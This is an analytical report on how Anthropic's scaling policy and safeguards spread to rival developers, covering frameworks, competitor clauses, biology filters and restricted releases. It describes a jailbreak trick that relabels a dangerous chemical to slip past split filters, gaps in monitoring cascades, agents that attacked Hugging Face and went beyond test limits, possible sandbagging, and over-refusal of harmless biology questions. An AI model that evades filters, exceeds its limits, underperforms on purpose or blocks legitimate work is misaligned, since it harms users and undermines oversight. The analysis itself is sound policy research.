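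King and Lenox also compared total emissions before and after 1990. Other things being equal, firms outside the programme increased their annual rate of improvement by about 11 percentage points, while members increased theirs by about 2. They suggest that Responsible Care may have helped by drawing attention to the firms that had not joined. However, the study's models explain very little of the variation between firms, and members may have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully. Toxic releases are also only part of what the codes covered.

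King and Lenox think opportunism explains the results. Membership made companies look alike from outside, so a poor performer could hide among better ones. It also offered some protection from liability, because after an accident a company could argue that it had followed accepted practice and had not been negligent. Liability can therefore encourage companies to adopt a standard without encouraging them to meet it. In *Policing Pollution*, an earlier study for Australia's Criminology Research Council, Cunningham (1994) also identified collective-action problems in the programme.

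The association later strengthened it. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the study by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now included third-party checks.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which American nuclear operators regulate one another. They rely on Joseph Rees, who judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. INPO had fewer members than the chemical association, and government regulation limited competition between them. INPO could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Peer pressure worked on operators who knew that their peers could call in the commission, which had the power to close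 a plant. INPO twice gave the commission its own assessment of an operator, and one of these cases ended in a shutdown order.

### What the cases have in common

Seat belts, CFC substitutes and INPO's standards all had government backing at some stage. Aerosols are the best example of companies copying a safer practice before a national rule required it, though some American states had already begun to act. Four cases cannot establish a general law, but they are consistent with Andrew King's later summary of what makes self-regulation work, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*: pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum for revising the rules. The four cases suggest five conditions under which a practice is likely to spread.

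1. Rivals can copy it cheaply. Car makers could use Volvo's patent, whereas the replacements for CFCs in refrigerators cost so much that they had to wait for regulation. In AI, a safety framework or an interpretability team is fairly easy to copy. Filters are more expensive, because they use computing power and turn away some legitimate users, and Anthropic doubts that any single company could manage protection against state-level attackers.

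2. The people who could reward the practice can see it. Shoppers could find out whether a spray contained CFCs, and New York required a label. Someone using an AI model notices when it refuses a question, but cannot tell how well the company guards the model's weights. The drawbacks of a safeguard are often easier for customers to see than its benefits.

3. Outsiders check whether companies do what they say. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because federal law required factories to report their emissions. AI has the beginnings of such checks: METR has reviewed part of one of Anthropic's Risk Reports, and Anthropic has promised access to embedded evaluators. But these are voluntary arrangements.

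4. Holding out is costly. Nuclear operators risked a shutdown, and drivers in Germany risked a fine. A frontier developer that ignores its rivals' safety practices mainly risks its reputation, although some governments have begun to turn parts of safety frameworks into legal duties. The leader may help to bring in such a law if it expects to cope with it better than its competitors, as DuPont did. Nvidia's complaint about Anthropic's lobbying implies a similar motive.

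5. Companies suffer from one another's accidents and do not compete too hard. The accident at Bhopal damaged the reputation of chemical companies that had nothing to do with it, and a serious AI accident could do the same to other developers. There are also few companies at the frontier, which makes it easier for them to watch one another. But they compete intensely for customers and staff, while INPO's members worked in an industry where regulation had already softened competition.

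## How the policy's design spread to other developers

By December 2025, eleven developers besides Anthropic had published safety frameworks. The order of publication is fairly clear, but it is harder to tell how much of this would have happened without Anthropic.

### The order of adoption

Anthropic published the RSP on 19 September 2023. A week later, METR, then called ARC Evals, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a general guide to such policies. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Google DeepMind released version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024.

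Later that month, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting. They promised to test their models for severe risks and to introduce the necessary safeguards. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published detailed policies. Four more companies joined later.

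The updated edition, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), lists nine further developers with frameworks: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. Most are American, but Cohere is Canadian, G42 is from the United Arab Emirates and Naver is South Korean. Meta had published its framework by April 2025, when OpenAI cited it in its own framework. Williams and Freund also counted eleven adopters in early 2026.

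Twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments and twelve frameworks had been published, so at least eight signatories had not published one. METR's list included no company from mainland China, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu, and it also lacked Mistral, the leading French developer. The other companies' frameworks do not restrain these competitors, which is one reason developers have wanted exceptions that depend on what their rivals do.

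### What other developers copied

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out a procedure much like Anthropic's. OpenAI tracks what its models can do in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has a High threshold, for abilities that significantly increase an existing danger, and a Critical threshold, for abilities that create a new kind of danger.

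Automated tests give the first indication of whether a model has reached a threshold. Staff collect the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The committee can accept the results or ask for slower work such as laboratory studies. For a model past a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguard against each, and an assessment of the remaining risk. The committee then recommends whether to release the model, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

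Several developers also describe the danger from biological weapons in similar terms. OpenAI's High threshold, like Anthropic's CBRN-3, concerns models that could help people with a basic technical background. Microsoft refers to a moderately skilled person, such as someone with a scientific or technical education, and G42 to someone with only introductory experience of biology. Google DeepMind instead identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then works out the minimum abilities the model would need.

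The table compares the frameworks of the three earliest adopters and gives METR's counts for the other nine developers. Each OpenAI and Google DeepMind entry begins with a word that compares the provision with Anthropic's current policy.

| Element | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Other nine developers, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage, automated R&D | Similar: two levels in three areas, including cybersecurity | Similar: Critical Capability Levels, with an earlier warning level for some risks | Six have them |
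| Tied safeguards | At least ASL-3 for chemical and biological weapons | Similar: safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Similar: a plan to reduce the risk at each critical level | All nine describe safeguards for released models |
| Security tiers | ASL-3; protection against states is only an industry recommendation | Changed: its own High standard | Changed: levels based on RAND's scale | Eight cover the security of model weights |
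| Halt conditions | No general promise to pause since February 2026 | Stronger: no further development at Critical until safeguards are specified | Stronger: conditions for halting release and development | Six for release, five for development |
| Internal oversight | Responsible Scaling Officer, with board approval in some cases | Changed: advisory committee, leadership and a board committee | Changed: a governance body must approve a safety case | All nine describe some form of accountability |
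| Outside review | Required for some Risk Reports, plus a yearly check on procedures | Looser: outside tests when "available and feasible" | Looser: outside parties "where required or appropriate" | METR counts this as part of accountability |

According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, Google DeepMind's framework requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that a model is safe enough to release.

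The eleven adopters' frameworks are less alike than the total makes them seem. Only OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had all nine elements that METR checked for. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had no capability thresholds, which are the "if" in an if-then commitment. Cohere's framework covers malware, discrimination and insecure code rather than concentrating on catastrophes. xAI lists thresholds and procedures that it "may" use.

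The least common element, included in seven of the twelve frameworks, was testing that tries to bring out everything a model can do. Eight had conditions for halting development, and all twelve included some accountability and a process for updating the document. This fits the expectation that companies will copy cheap practices first, though eleven also covered the security of model weights, which can be expensive. METR recorded what companies had written, not what they had done. It also based its original list of elements on the first three frameworks, so its counts partly measure how closely later frameworks resemble those three.

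OpenAI's condition for halting development became relevant in 2026. Under version 2, OpenAI must halt development of a model that reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August, it announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached this level. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model had met the threshold and said that stronger safeguards were needed.

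A partial pause could be consistent with the policy, because the halt ends once OpenAI has specified the safeguards. But OpenAI was introducing those requirements while it developed the model they were supposed to restrain. The condition had some effect, but OpenAI could decide what would satisfy it. Anthropic has the same freedom under its own policy.

### How much of this was Anthropic's doing

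In February 2026 Anthropic claimed that the RSP had encouraged other companies to adopt somewhat similar standards. As evidence, it said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight, so the phrase fits OpenAI better. The order of events can't show whether the RSP influenced either company, because other influences were at work in the same period.

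METR has a strong claim to the underlying idea. Its 2023 guide calls for five things:

- limits, meaning the dangerous abilities that would make further scaling unsafe
- protections against those dangers
- evaluations that give early warning
- a response, including a pause if the protections are not ready
- accountability, so that outsiders can check whether the company keeps its promises

These cover most of what the eleven adopters have in common with Anthropic. The guide credits Paul Christiano with "much of the intellectual content and design" and thanks Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language. Karnofsky later led development of version 3.0 at Anthropic, according to Williams and Freund. People following the subject at the time also saw METR as the source. In *Responsible Scaling Policies* (October 2023), elifland, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, described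 RSPs as an ARC Evals proposal of which Anthropic had implemented a version.

METR also wrote in the guide that it had been consulting several parties. A week after Anthropic's announcement, METR thought it was realistic to hope that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months. OpenAI could have learned about the idea directly from METR, but METR doesn't say so in the guide. A footnote about who had discussed responsible scaling mentions a California state senator, the British technology minister Michelle Donelan and Anthropic, but not OpenAI.

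The British government was another influence. Donelan had spoken about responsible scaling by late September 2023, before OpenAI or Google DeepMind had published a framework. The government also asked leading developers to describe their safety policies ahead of its November summit, which gave them a reason to put something in writing regardless of what Anthropic did. This pressure doesn't explain the timing of the two frameworks well, since OpenAI's came out a month after the summit and Google DeepMind's six months after.

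Some of the work probably began before the RSP. METR's guide mentions that several AI companies had already promised, in commitments announced by the White House, to test whether their models could copy themselves. Three months is also a short time to design a company-wide system from nothing, so OpenAI may have started parts of its framework by September. Anthropic's announcement could still have given OpenAI a reason to finish and publish it.

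The Seoul commitments are a simpler explanation than Anthropic's example for why the other nine developers adopted frameworks. METR's comparison of frameworks covered three in August 2024 and twelve sixteen months later. The commitments cannot explain the first three, which predate the commitments. Anthropic may still have had some indirect influence on the other companies, if the governments and companies that drafted the commitments used the existing frameworks as a model. The order of events is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

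The wording of later frameworks suggests that developers borrowed from one another as well as from Anthropic. Microsoft grades risks as low, medium, high or critical, the same four labels OpenAI used before it dropped "low" and "medium" in version 2. Amazon's term "Critical Capability Thresholds" resembles Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels". This is only weak evidence, since companies may choose common terms independently. Williams and Freund say that many companies modelled their frameworks on the RSP, but the shared terms suggest that not every company simply copied it.

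The best evidence of Anthropic's influence is a footnote in the second version of OpenAI's framework. In it, OpenAI says its adoption of Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports "parallels Anthropic's updated RSP", as an example of how other companies' updated frameworks had informed its own. OpenAI had little to gain from crediting a competitor, so this is more persuasive than Anthropic's account of its own success. But the footnote concerns two kinds of report in a 2025 revision and does not show why OpenAI created a framework in 2023. In another footnote, OpenAI partly credits Meta for the criteria it uses to decide which dangers to track.

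Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is less specific, saying that the "broader conversation" about such frameworks informed it.

On this evidence, several developers would probably have adopted similar policies even without Anthropic, because METR was promoting the idea and governments were asking for safety policies. Anthropic showed that a company competing at the frontier could adopt such a policy, and OpenAI later followed at least one of its practices. Anthropic may also have led other companies to adopt their first frameworks months earlier, but nobody outside those companies can say how much earlier.

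### Exceptions for what rivals do

METR saw from the beginning that the policies could increase risk if only careful developers slowed down. In its 2023 guide, it therefore suggested a competitor clause. A developer could continue scaling without adequate protections if it considered the risk from other companies' scaling unacceptably high and had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the exception and that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's policy has contained some kind of exception since its first version.

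OpenAI added a competitor clause in April 2025. It applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's reasoning is that the world would then already be more dangerous, so its own safeguards could prevent less of the harm. It may lower its requirements in that area only if it has rigorously confirmed what the rival did and meets three conditions:

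1. It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support this claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, and that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above medium risk. OpenAI says in the framework that it wants to avoid a race to the bottom. The third condition, that a company using the exception must stay more protective than its rival, would help if everyone adopted it. Two companies bound by it could not take turns undercutting each other, because only the one with the stronger safeguards could lower them, and it would have to stop before it reached its rival's level.

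The condition protects less well when the rival has no such rule. If the rival's safeguards are very weak, OpenAI can weaken its own considerably and still have stronger ones. The main protection is then OpenAI's judgment about overall risk. OpenAI would also have to find out what safeguards a rival uses, which is difficult when developers keep their security measures secret.

Competitors can also influence OpenAI's decisions when the exception isn't used. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. The framework does not separately require OpenAI to announce that this affected a decision.

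ConductAtlas notes a related concern at Google DeepMind, which expects its security measures to bring their full benefit only if they become widespread in the industry. For example, if two companies have equally dangerous models and only one protects its weights well, a thief can steal the other's. The public then remains exposed to the same kind of attack despite the first company's spending on security.

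In version 3.0, Anthropic added a rule that works in the opposite direction. If it has strong evidence that a competitor uses more effective protections, it promises to make a significant effort to match them if it can do so at a similar cost. Williams and Freund welcome this as support for a race to the top and encourage other companies to copy it. However, a rule like this spreads only affordable improvements, since it doesn't require Anthropic to match a rival's much more expensive safeguard.

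Competitors have also put pressure on Anthropic by criticising how it applies its policy. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, publicly objected that the tests Anthropic used to conclude that a model had not reached its AI R&D threshold were not good enough. Anthropic had made this criticism possible by publishing the threshold and its reasoning. Rivals have a commercial motive to criticise, but they also have the expertise to find weaknesses that customers and most officials would miss.

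### How rivals responded to version 3.0

When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, Williams and Freund hoped other companies would copy its Risk Reports and Roadmaps. They feared some would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, especially commitments to pause, without offering more transparency in return. At the time, no other frontier developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

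Google DeepMind strengthened its framework less than two months later. Version 3.1 introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which prompt an assessment and proportionate safeguards when a risk becomes significant but before a model reaches a critical level. It also raised the security standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", according to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The new standard adds protection against well-resourced non-state attackers and against insiders, whereas Anthropic had relaxed its own requirement on insiders in 2025.

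Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published in October, resembles Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. It covers how people could misuse the model, tests against both kinds of capability level, safeguards, independent outside testing and the possibility that the model deliberately underperformed. It concentrates on a single model, while *Risk Report* also discusses unreleased models. Anthropic's section on misalignment, the danger that models pursue goals their makers did not intend, sets out eight numbered claims in support of its assessment and includes Claude's review of the reasoning.

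Google may not have taken the idea from Anthropic. Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 3.0 of its own framework in September 2025, five months before Anthropic introduced Risk Reports, and described assessments that would end with an explicit decision on whether the risk was acceptable. The title of the Argon document, "Safety & Security Report", also resembles the name of a report that developers are expected to provide under the European Union's code of practice.

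OpenAI has an additional document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with similar links to the code. It is organised around "systemic risk" and "risk tiers", terms that also appear in the code. As legal duties spread, companies will increasingly have a reason to produce similar documents whether or not they admire each other's policies.

There is no clear sign that any rival has used version 3.0 to justify weaker commitments. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had begun rewriting its Preparedness Framework. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links the company's safety changes to Astra's abilities and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore had reasons apart from Anthropic's example to see problems with its existing safeguards.

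By late September, OpenAI was also calling for more documentation. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. OpenAI wanted these documents to eventually become full safety cases like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but accepted that this was still an aspiration. The documents would overlap with Anthropic's Risk Reports, which are published periodically, but OpenAI wants them written before training continues.

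OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, after Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi praised the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. The Roadmap seems to have attracted less interest, and there is no sign so far that a leading rival has adopted one.

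OpenAI has since proposed applying the if-then design to the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December, describes a post by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They suggest that developers share capability thresholds and that each show it has adequate safeguards before its models pass the next one. The company argues that common standards would keep careful developers from falling behind. It cites its own pause in training that autumn, which set it back against competitors and which it undertook without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Anthropic had used much the same argument about collective action when it rewrote the RSP.

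The proposal would change how developers measure a threshold. Anthropic looks for particular dangerous abilities, while OpenAI would combine other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity might show general progress before anyone has identified a specific danger. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that scores would be hard to compare across laboratories and that the measure misses gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published scores also come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

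The first shared threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* explains that OpenAI chose this focus because monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits, and a developer that rejected them would face no penalty unless governments or other companies created one.

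## Biological safeguards at rival companies after May 2025

Filters against biological weapons cost a developer more than a written framework does, so they are a harder test of whether rivals follow Anthropic.

### What Anthropic switched on

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company had not determined that the model needed them. Opus 4 did clearly better than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on tests related to weapons, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tried before. In a trial where participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon, access to Opus 4 improved the quality of their plans 2.53-fold over a group that had only the internet, according to Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025), which cites the model's system card, the developer's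 safety document for the model. Anthropic considered this result too close to the threshold to rule out the need for ASL-3.

Anthropic also wanted practice with the safeguards. It expected its first attempt to have faults and preferred to find them before a model definitely needed the protection. It reserved the right to remove the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

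According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), making a biological weapon takes a long time, requires a lot of knowledge and often fails, so an attacker would need a model's help repeatedly. The filters therefore mainly target universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a subject. Anthropic did not design the filters to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin.

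To build the classifiers, staff wrote a "constitution" that sorted uses of Claude into three groups: prohibited, clearly acceptable, and acceptable but related to the threat. They used it to generate artificial examples of requests and answers, then trained language models on them to tell harmful exchanges from harmless ones. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outside researchers to look for universal jailbreaks. When someone found one, a language model wrote many variants, and staff used these to train a classifier to block similar attacks. The company aimed to do this within days or weeks.

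Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls. The most unusual one limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Weights are very large files, so a thief needs either a fast connection or a lot of time. If the weights took up one terabyte and the company limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second, copying them would take more than nine days, which would give security staff time to notice. Anthropic called its first version of these limits preliminary.

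### What the filters cost

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives figures for two generations of the system.

| | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Result against attacks | Jailbreak success fell from 86% to 4.4% | One high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals of harmless questions | 0.38 percentage points more | 0.05% of harmless questions |

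The two results against attacks aren't directly comparable, because the first comes from 10,000 artificially generated jailbreaks and the second from more than 1,700 hours that people spent trying to break the system.

Anthropic's first generation of filters judged questions and answers separately, and attackers exploited this. For example, they could tell Claude to call a dangerous chemical a "food flavoring" so that the answer looked harmless by itself. Anthropic replaced the two filters with one that reads the question and answer together. This cut successful attacks by more than half but needed 50% more computing power.

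To reduce the computation required, Anthropic added a probe that screens all traffic first. The probe is a small classifier that looks for signs of harmful content in the calculations Claude has already made while writing its answer. Only suspicious exchanges go on to the classifier that requires more computation. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because an alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

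Over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the second-generation system refused about one harmless question in 2,000. The rate could be much higher for people who ask about biology. If 1% of harmless questions concerned biology and all of the mistaken refusals fell on them, the system would have refused 5% of harmless biology questions.

In terms of the two-firm game, Anthropic greatly reduced *c*, the cost of running the safeguard, and published the method. The other cost, *b*, is the business lost to a more permissive rival. It became much more important in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions and is available only to vetted users. When Fable 5's filters detect a restricted request, a less capable Claude model answers instead.

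At launch, these substitutions left more than 95% of sessions unaffected, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. That figure covers the filters for biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model's abilities. Biologists were affected much more, because Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that waiting for more precise filters would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

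In August, Anthropic reported that new filters had reduced the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If both figures cover the same kind of traffic, 100 blocks at launch would have fallen to 15 and then to 9. Neither figure shows what share of biology questions Fable still blocks, and most biology research tasks remain restricted.

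### Safeguards at other developers

OpenAI was approaching its own threshold before Anthropic activated ASL-3. In February 2025, in the system card for deep research, a tool that compiles reports from the web, OpenAI warned that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In April it released the models o3 and o4-mini with an automated monitor that checked conversations for biological risks. The same month, it published the second version of its Preparedness Framework, which tied safeguards to the High threshold.

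In June, a month after the launch of Opus 4, OpenAI announced that it expected forthcoming models to reach the High level in biology and described the safeguards it was preparing. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as having reached that level. Like Anthropic, OpenAI did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. It classified the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way in August.

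OpenAI's monitoring also relies on a sequence of checks. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design that compares the companies' filters, reports that small, fast classifiers select what a slower model called the Safety Reasoner should assess. The Safety Reasoner sometimes runs separately from the answer so that users don't have to wait, but a harmful answer might then reach the user before the check is complete. Any such sequence also depends on its first stage, since the stronger classifier never examines what the earlier one misses.

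Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, published in August 2025, reported that the model had reached the early warning level for CBRN weapons in Google DeepMind's framework. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, published in January 2026, describes work on detecting misuse from Gemini's internal calculations, similar to Anthropic's probes for Claude.

| Developer | Trigger | Safeguard | Disclosure |
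|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Could not rule out the CBRN-3 threshold, May 2025 | Filters on questions and answers; ASL-3 security | Reports on the safeguards, with figures for false refusals and computing |
| OpenAI | Treated ChatGPT agent as High, July 2025 | Fast classifiers followed by a reasoning model | Advance warning in June; system card in July |
| Google DeepMind | Early warning level, August 2025 | Probes for detecting misuse | Model card; research paper on the probes |

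xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 but did not publish a model card until August. The card described filters for requests about biological and chemical weapons. Meta's framework focuses on whether to release a model at all. If a model would significantly help someone carry out one of the catastrophes that Meta lists, the company keeps it in-house until it has reduced the risk.

That approach suits a developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Such a developer can't rely on filters, because users can run the model without them. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing. OpenAI faced this problem when it released an open-weight model called gpt-oss in August 2025. Before the release, its researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology, as an attacker might, and concluded that it still fell short of the High level. Such a test can support a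 decision to release a model, but the developer can't recall the weights if someone later finds a better way to train the model.

### Did the others follow Anthropic?

When Anthropic assessed the RSP in February 2026, it claimed that some companies had built bioweapons classifiers "in a similar vein to our ASL-3 defenses". Anthropic did not name the companies or offer evidence that they had copied it.

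The dates make it unlikely that OpenAI acted mainly because of the ASL-3 launch. OpenAI had warned about its models three months before Opus 4 and deployed a biological monitor one month before. It had also set a threshold that would soon require stronger safeguards. The simplest explanation is that both companies' models were reaching a similar level of ability and both companies had planned for it.

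The companies may also have drawn on similar advice. Anthropic consulted biosecurity specialists partly through a meeting organised by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that it founded with OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Specialists who advise several developers can lead them towards the same safeguards without any company copying another.

There is better evidence that Anthropic influenced the technology. Its researchers published the first classifier method in early 2025, before OpenAI deployed its monitor in April, so OpenAI could have learned from it. The Gemini paper cites work by Anthropic and other researchers as showing that probes can serve as a first check on misuse that uses little compute. But it traces the general technique of running a less compute-intensive check before a more intensive one to a 2001 paper on object detection in images. Google had several sources for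 the idea, and the citation does not show that Google would have left Gemini unprotected without Anthropic.

In biology, Anthropic also lacked the clear evidence it had hoped would persuade other companies. It supported a large laboratory trial to find out how much its models helped, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished.

The evidence therefore suggests that Anthropic had limited influence. OpenAI would probably have introduced biological safeguards in 2025 anyway, but Anthropic made effective filters easier for other companies to build by publishing its methods and their costs.

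### The dispute over blocked questions

Complaints about Fable 5 spread in the summer of 2026. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) reported that users had posted screenshots of blocked questions about caterpillars and mitochondria. Derya Unutmaz, a physician, complained that the model wouldn't list the main unanswered questions in cancer research. Some users threatened to cancel their subscriptions.

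Biologists had trouble with other Claude models as well. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes Claude's filters as erratic. Within a single week, Opus refused to explain a *k*-mer, a basic term for a short stretch of genetic sequence, but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses.

The researcher and a colleague, the molecular biologist Joshua Quick, then compared Claude with four leading open-weight models. They asked each model how saponin, a plant compound, helps remove human DNA from patient samples, which makes the microbes in them easier to identify. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but all the other models answered, including the older Opus 5. Quick scored the best answers from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 85% and the Opus 5 answer at 75%. DeepSeek's answer cost $0.05, and Opus 5's cost $2.15.

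This was a single question with one judge, so it is weak evidence of the models' overall quality. It does show that a scientist could get a better answer from a free-to-download model than from Claude. Because the question was legitimate, the result doesn't show that the open models would provide useful help with a weapon. Anthropic argues for strict filters because Fable 5, in its view, could give an attacker abilities that aren't available anywhere else.

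In *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, published on cremieux.xyz, an anonymous biologist argued that Anthropic made strong claims about biological risk without good public evidence, and that governments might respond with harsh rules for AI and biotechnology. If every new model had to have the filters that Fable 5 had at launch, people could no longer ask about their own health or their undergraduate coursework. Anthropic wants others to adopt its safeguards, so a badly designed one could do harm far beyond Anthropic's own customers.

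Anthropic replies that legitimate and dangerous research can look alike. Scientists developing the blood-pressure drug captopril, for instance, isolated toxic parts of snake venom, and makers of live vaccines must grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. An attacker can present a dangerous task as such work. In September, the company said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026).

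Outsiders have struggled to check how large the danger is. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks relied largely on subjective evidence. The company had given outside assessors a nearly final version of the model to test for other dangers, but it had disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological ones. The reviewers recommended that third parties verify Anthropic's main claims.

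Some critics might also suspect a commercial motive. Anthropic has its own biology laboratory and plans to run drug programmes, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, so restricting Fable could hold back potential competitors. However, Anthropic has developed a Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government to give professional researchers access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported in September that the first participants had enrolled, though Mythos 5.1 was then available only to a set of American organisations. The programme weakens the suspicion, but Anthropic still decides which scientists can use its best biology model.

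In an October reply to a critic, Nathan Calvin, Amodei listed the filters among safety decisions that had been "very costly to us commercially". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agreed that these decisions had cost the company a lot, but thought that other considerations had forced it to make several of them.

There is some independent evidence of lost business. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of its interventions, though he was not talking only about biology. During the July complaints, an X account called HealthRanger promoted a free AI service as a "real AI engine" that would answer questions about cancer research and vaccines. This promotion directly advertised permissiveness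 against Claude, but it did not come from a frontier developer.

Rivals had biological filters by 2026, but filters can be much broader at one company than at another, so Anthropic could still lose biologists to its competitors. It responded by narrowing its filters. The company says the filters in Fable 5.2 are as robust as the ones they replaced. If so, customer pressure has made the filters more accurate without weakening them.

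## Restricted releases and outside evaluators in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic gave up sales by keeping a finished model from most of its customers, and some secrecy by letting outsiders watch how it built the next one. Its main rivals did something similar soon afterwards.

### Models held back for their hacking ability

Anthropic's Mythos models are very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, which helps both attackers and defenders. If everyone gets such a model on the same day, attackers can use a newly found flaw before anyone repairs it. Anthropic let partners use Mythos for defence first, and opened general access to a model of this class only in June 2026, when it released Fable 5 with its filters. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei later counted the delay among the safety decisions that had hurt Anthropic commercially.

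OpenAI then limited access to the cyber features of GPT-6 Astra, and Google at first opened Gemini 4 Argon only to a restricted group. Both companies acted after Anthropic and may have been following its example, but OpenAI would probably have restricted Astra even if Anthropic had never built Mythos. OpenAI's framework had required safeguards at the Critical level since April 2025, and Astra reached that level in cybersecurity. In July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had also reported incidents in which its models' activity went beyond the intended limits of a test.

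Anthropic's restraint may still have mattered because of OpenAI's competitor clause. If Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could have considered lowering its requirements for Astra.

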